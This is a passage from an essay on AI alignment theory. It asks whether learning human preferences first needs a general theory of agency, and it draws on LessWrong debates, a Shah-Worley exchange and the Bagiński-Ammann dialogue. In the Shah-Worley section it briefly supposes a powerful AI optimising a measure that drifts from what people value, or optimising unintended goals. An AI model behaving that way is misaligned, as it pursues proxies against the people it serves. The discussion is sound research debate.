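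The condition may also exclude the party planner. Gilg and colleagues describe a chatbot as predicting what a helpful assistant would say, and the language model behind Smallville may similarly predict what the party planner would do. If those predictions are thoughts, the model is a puppeteer and the party planner is its marionette. The party planner has no puppeteer, and can have desires of its own, if the model has no thoughts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would probably say that it has none, since they doubt that a language model alone is an agent. But it would be odd if the party planner could want a party only because the model had no thoughts.

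One could drop the condition and find another reason to deny that the novelist's characters want anything. That they never act outside her imagination may not be enough, because the party planner never acts outside a simulated town, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a human living in a simulation would still have desires.

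## Does a theory of human preferences need a metatheory first?

Researchers disagree about whether finding out what people prefer requires first deciding what else can have preferences, such as whether a simulated party planner wants a party. Some think that a method for inferring people's preferences needs a general account of preference that covers any object. Others think that an account of human preferences is enough, or that engineers could build helpful machines before anyone had either account.

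### Extracting preferences from any object

In her 2009 LessWrong post *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts*, Anna Salamon asked why anyone would design an agent that considers what it "could" and "should" do, instead of a jumble of wires that isn't an agent. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor, saw no important distinction between the two, because an agent is one kind of jumble of wires.

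Another participant defined an agent as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. By this definition, brains implement agents, while planets and rocks don't. A critic didn't exactly dispute this, but knew of no way to make the judgement precise. The critic also distrusted any theory that could find preferences in humans but not, by the same method, in a tree or a rock, even if the rock's preferences turned out to be ridiculous. The argument runs roughly as follows:

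1. A procedure for extracting preferences from people relies on a judgement that human brains contain preferences, and on a view of where in the brain to find them.
2. When people make this judgement informally, they use their own brains to interpret the system, and they can't write that ability into a procedure.
3. Only a theory that applies to any object would explain where the line between agents and other things falls, instead of assuming that it falls around humans.
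4. So a procedure for humans needs a general theory.

The critic supported the third premise with the example of someone in 3000 BC who had just died. She can no longer affect the world, so she behaves like a tree, but she and the tree hardly have the same preferences. The defender of the definition answered that someone could in theory still recover her algorithm until her brain decayed. One might add that she would have kept pursuing her aims if she had revived. But a tree would also pursue aims if something rearranged it enough, and the critic wanted a theory to explain why reviving her counts and rearranging the tree doesn't.

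The participant Silas Barta made the same point from the other direction. Physicists can describe a planet's motion as the solution to a minimisation problem, so he asked why we shouldn't say that the planet prefers to minimise that quantity. The reply was that many different functions have a maximum or minimum at the planet's actual path, and nothing singles out the physicists' function as its preference. The orbit is also consistent with the planet wanting to be a whale and being unable to become one. Physicists could describe a woman's movements by the same kind of minimisation, and this would have nothing to do with what she wants.

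These examples show that the informal definition is incomplete, but not that a theory of human preferences needs a metatheory first. People measured temperature long before physicists knew what it was, and a procedure for extracting human preferences might work before anyone can explain why. The defender made the related point that the informal notion of an agent was good enough for understanding Salamon's question. The critic agreed, but thought that extracting preferences required more precision.

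A better reason for generality is that it would allow testing on nonhuman systems, which isn't possible with a method designed only for humans. In a related discussion, one participant asked how anyone would know that the extracted preferences were right and not the product of a subtle bug, and whether the method could first be tried on a hydrogen atom, a DNA molecule or a microbe. The reply was that an atom may be no simpler than a person, since closer study keeps revealing more detail, and that small closed systems such as computer models would be suitable test cases.

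### Would different starting points lead to the same answer?

The critic added that even a general method would need some initial specification of preferences to start interpreting. For a rock, the result would be arbitrary because it would depend on that starting point. But humans might have enough structure to act as a "strong attractor", so that different starting points would lead to nearly the same result.

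A toy model with invented numbers shows what this would mean. Suppose an interpreter guesses how much weight a woman gives to comfort, plans her evenings accordingly and watches how she reacts. Her reactions suggest a weight of 0.6, and after each round the interpreter moves halfway towards it:

new guess = 0.5 × old guess + 0.5 × 0.6

An interpreter who starts at 0 moves to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, and one who starts at 1 moves to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. After ten rounds, both are within 0.001 of 0.6. A rock doesn't react, so someone interpreting one has nothing to move towards and keeps their first guess.

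The woman's reactions can correct the guess only if the interpreter reads them the right way round. An interpreter who assumes she hates whatever she appears to welcome would take every smile as a complaint and settle on −0.6. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation with the signs reversed, and more observation wouldn't correct it. So there are at least two attractors, and the interpreter needs a normative assumption to start near the right one. Convergence also wouldn't prove the shared answer correct, although a failure to converge would be a clear warning.

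If humans have this structure, the case for a general theory is weaker, because researchers could test a procedure without applying it to things like rocks. They could run it on the same person from many reasonable starting points and see whether the results agreed. Nobody in the discussion offered such a test, and the critic said only that the attractor was possible.

### An account for human beings only

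Armstrong's optimism about learning human values suggests an argument for doing without the general theory. If researchers can identify the assumptions that people already share about one another, they can use those assumptions to determine human preferences without settling whether rocks have preferences.

This works best where people agree. Most people would say that a drunk man who insists on driving home is making a mistake by his own standards, and they don't need a theory of agency to say it. People agree less about whether a shopper who pays less to a rude seller is biased. A procedure could handle moderate disagreement by leaving some rankings open, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do for people who can't compare two options.

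Larger differences cause more trouble. LessWrong participants discussed Gene Ray, who spent years promoting a theory that every rotation of the earth contains four simultaneous days. One thought there was no uniquely correct way to separate his values from his delusions, and another suspected that little of him would remain without the delusions. A third warned them against using common sense to predict the output of a process that nobody yet knew how to specify. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to anyone confident that the process would work. In Ray's case, the shared assumptions conflict, because people normally discount false beliefs but also respect what someone has devoted his life to.

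A theory of human preferences also can't completely avoid the question of which entities have preferences, because parts of a person may have them too. If one part of a mind sets the mind's aims and a second, conscious part carries them out, one could extract the preferences of the whole person, of the conscious part alone, or of some compromise between the two. In everyday life, people usually attribute preferences to the whole person. But when they say "it was the drink talking", they treat only part of what someone did as that person's own.

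Armstrong excludes judgements that result from drugs or brain surgery, but if medication helped a depressed woman want to see her friends again, most people would accept that wish. They would be much less willing to accept a wish to give away her savings if she formed it during a manic episode. People can use shared assumptions to judge both cases because they have long experience of illness and recovery.

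Nobody has comparable experience of a person whose mind runs on a computer and who can copy herself or edit how much she cares about comfort. Some assumptions that are safe for present-day humans would also fail for her. For example, we can be fairly confident that the subatomic details of a woman's brain don't affect what she prefers, but that might be wrong if a future computer used those details to run her mind.

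One could ask people in advance which changes they would endorse, and so use their meta-preferences instead of a general theory, but this covers only the changes they can imagine. A theory of human preferences may therefore be enough for helping the people alive today, but not for setting a permanent standard for their descendants.

### Building a helper without a theory of preferences

In 2019 Armstrong set out what a solution to aligning AI with human values would need, including an actual grounded definition of human preferences. Rohin Shah gave the argument that such a definition is not a priority because a superintelligent AI could work out our preferences by itself, so we need only make sure it has an incentive to do so and to satisfy them.

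Gordon Worley thought that this only deferred the problem. It assumes that we can keep the AI aligned with us until it has finished working out our preferences, and he thought that we would need a theory of preferences to judge whether its way of working them out was acceptable. He compared our present understanding of values to the foundations of mathematics about 120 years earlier. Mathematicians then had a set theory that mostly worked but led to contradictions when pushed far enough, and they had to warn one another which uses to avoid. Worley feared that a powerful AI would push our understanding of values far enough to reach contradictions too.

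Shah answered that Worley had described a theory of preferences, which is less than a grounded definition. A theory might say, for instance, that a woman's preferences are the judgements in her mental models, combined by weights. A grounded definition would also require a computation that produced some representation of her actual preferences. Shah was mostly arguing that nobody needs the definition in advance. He was unsure about the theory, but he could imagine doing without it:

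1. A theory of optimisation and agents could show what a system is optimising for.
2. Engineers could use it to point a system at a human being, so that the system was trying to help that person.
3. Such a system could learn what the person wants as it went along.
4. So engineers could be confident enough to switch it on before they had a theory of human preferences.

Worley objected that the system might still optimise for something we didn't want, and that ruling this out would require a theory of what we want. Shah replied that if the system could end up optimising for something other than helping, the engineers had the wrong theory of optimisation. He admitted that his proposal hid details in the words "optimisation", "try" and "help", and to a lesser extent in "human", but not in "want". It wasn't obvious to him that any precise definition of helping has to mention what the person wants.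 Even if a good future requires us to understand our preferences eventually, that doesn't explain why we must do it before building the AI.

Shah is right that a helper needn't begin with a list of someone's preferences. A new nurse can ask a patient what he wants, notice when he winces and avoid doing anything irreversible. But she can do this because she already assumes that a wince means pain and that a confused patient may not mean what he says. A machine needs similar assumptions to distinguish helping the tea drinker from indulging her habit. So the idea of help seems to contain normative assumptions about preferences, even if it doesn't contain a full theory of them.

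"Try" raises a different difficulty, because engineers can't know that a machine is trying to help unless they know what its goal is. That is the content question applied to the machine. Shah's proposal therefore replaces a theory of human preferences with part of a metatheory, or at least with one that covers the machines engineers build. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* by jbkjr (2021), Shah wrote that the post understated how insufficient the intentional stance is for AI alignment, which suggests that he wouldn't rely on Dennett alone for an account of trying.

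### Trusting friends

When Worley published his own research agenda in 2020, Shah said that he and his friends are all confused about human values, yet he considers them more or less aligned with him. He thought an AI system like them but far more intelligent sounded broadly fine.

Worley expected that making a friend ten times more intelligent would do more harm than good. He thought people's mistakes usually stay small because people aren't very effective, and that well-intentioned dictators have done great damage once they had the power to act on their misunderstandings. Shah disagreed and asked whether Worley would then prefer his friends to be less intelligent. Worley accepted that humanity would be safer from itself if everyone were less intelligent, since chimpanzees are in no danger of driving themselves extinct because one of them strongly wants something.

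Worley and Shah also disagreed about evidence, which matters more here than their disagreement about intelligence. Worley held that we can't infer from behaviour alone that a friend shares our values, and that any gap between what we measure and what we care about becomes dangerous when a powerful system optimises the measure. Shah said he relies on much more than behaviour, including what he knows about human evolution and how he imagines he would act in a friend's place. For an AI system, he would want to know what its training rewarded, and to test how it responds to hypothetical situations while it is still simple enough to understand. He also complained that Worley kept asserting, without argument, that the gap would be disastrous.

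Shah's additional evidence makes trust more reasonable. But imagining oneself in a friend's place works because friends have similar minds, which is the shared human background that the human-only account relies on. It helps much less with a machine, so trust has to rest mostly on studying the machine's training and testing it early. Charlie Steiner thought that people could trust an AI to discover the structure of human values even if they couldn't check the answer, as long as the process was trustworthy. That leaves open what makes a process trustworthy to people who can't recognise a right answer.

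In the 2019 exchange, Worley wanted to work on a theory mainly as a precaution. Neither side had a decisive argument, and he would rather develop a theory that turned out to be unnecessary than be without one if it was needed. Shah agreed, but pointed out that the same argument applied to many problems in AI safety, such as learning to detect optimisation. Worley added that few people were working on the theory and that it might be tractable, because nobody had previously needed one this precise.

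By the end they agreed that people who want to develop a theory of human preferences should do so, and that the field should welcome them and introduce newcomers to the problem. Worley didn't claim that other researchers should switch to it. They still disagreed about whether the theory was necessary, and Worley attributed this to deeper beliefs that he hadn't managed to make explicit.

### Are values and agents one subject?

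Worley and Shah assumed that one could study human preferences and agents separately. The AI safety researchers Mateusz Bagiński and Nora Ammann question this in their dialogue *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'*. They start from expected utility theory, in which an agent has beliefs that change with evidence and preferences that mostly stay fixed. Ammann objects that this theory describes an agent's preferences at one moment, but not how a real agent comes to have them or how they develop.

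She also thinks people misuse the theory when they explain choices by preferences inferred from those same choices, as though they had found an object inside the agent. Bagiński suggests two defences of expected utility theory. It might be an ideal worth approaching even if nobody can reach it, or a simplification, like the physicist's ideal gas, to which one can add realistic detail.

Ammann accepts that considerations of rationality constrain real agents, but denies that adding an account of childhood would be enough. People keep meeting things that their existing concepts don't prepare them for. Someone who has always valued "keeping in touch with friends" may have to decide whether exchanging messages with a program that imitates a friend counts. Her old preferences don't rank this option, because she formed them without the concept. In Ammann's view, such changes are a normal part of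 being an agent, and a theory that treats values as fixed by default misdescribes values. How often these changes happen is an empirical question. She expects them to be frequent, though she admits that their frequency would be hard to measure.

Ammann goes further, proposing that beliefs and values are the same type of thing, so that every change in belief is also a change in value, though often one too small to notice. The umbrella example gives this some support. If a woman takes an umbrella when p × W exceeds 1, then raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 has the same effect on this choice as raising W from 3 to 6. But an observer could offer her a bet on rain. If money is worth the same to her in wet weather and dry, whether she accepts depends on p and not on W, so the observer can tell the two changes apart. Bagiński agrees that beliefs and values are aspects of one kind of thing, but thinks distinguishing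 them is still useful for some purposes. The bet suggests that the distinction is useful, at least for ordinary choices.

Their dialogue also considers which changes in values are legitimate. Ammann wants to judge a change mainly by how it came about, for example whether it respected the person's autonomy, and not by whether the new values are good. She concedes that strong versions of her criteria would wrongly condemn most ways of raising children. The criteria also assume that we can tell where one agent ends and another begins, although every agent is influenced by its surroundings. So to judge whether an advertisement legitimately changed a woman's preferences, we need at least part of a theory of agents.

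Ammann expects that a complete understanding of what an agent is would include an understanding of how values change. If so, a finished metatheory would contain the general part of a theory of human preferences. But studying how people's values change could be one of the best ways to develop the metatheory, so the metatheory doesn't necessarily have to come first.

A commenter on the dialogue doubted that there is a privileged order. A biologist who starts from the physical world has to explain how separate individuals arose and why some of them came to reason coherently. A decision theorist can instead assume coherence, for example by requiring that nobody can reliably exploit the agent's bets, and deduce what such an agent must be like. But the decision theorist usually takes for granted the separate individuals that the biologist has to explain.
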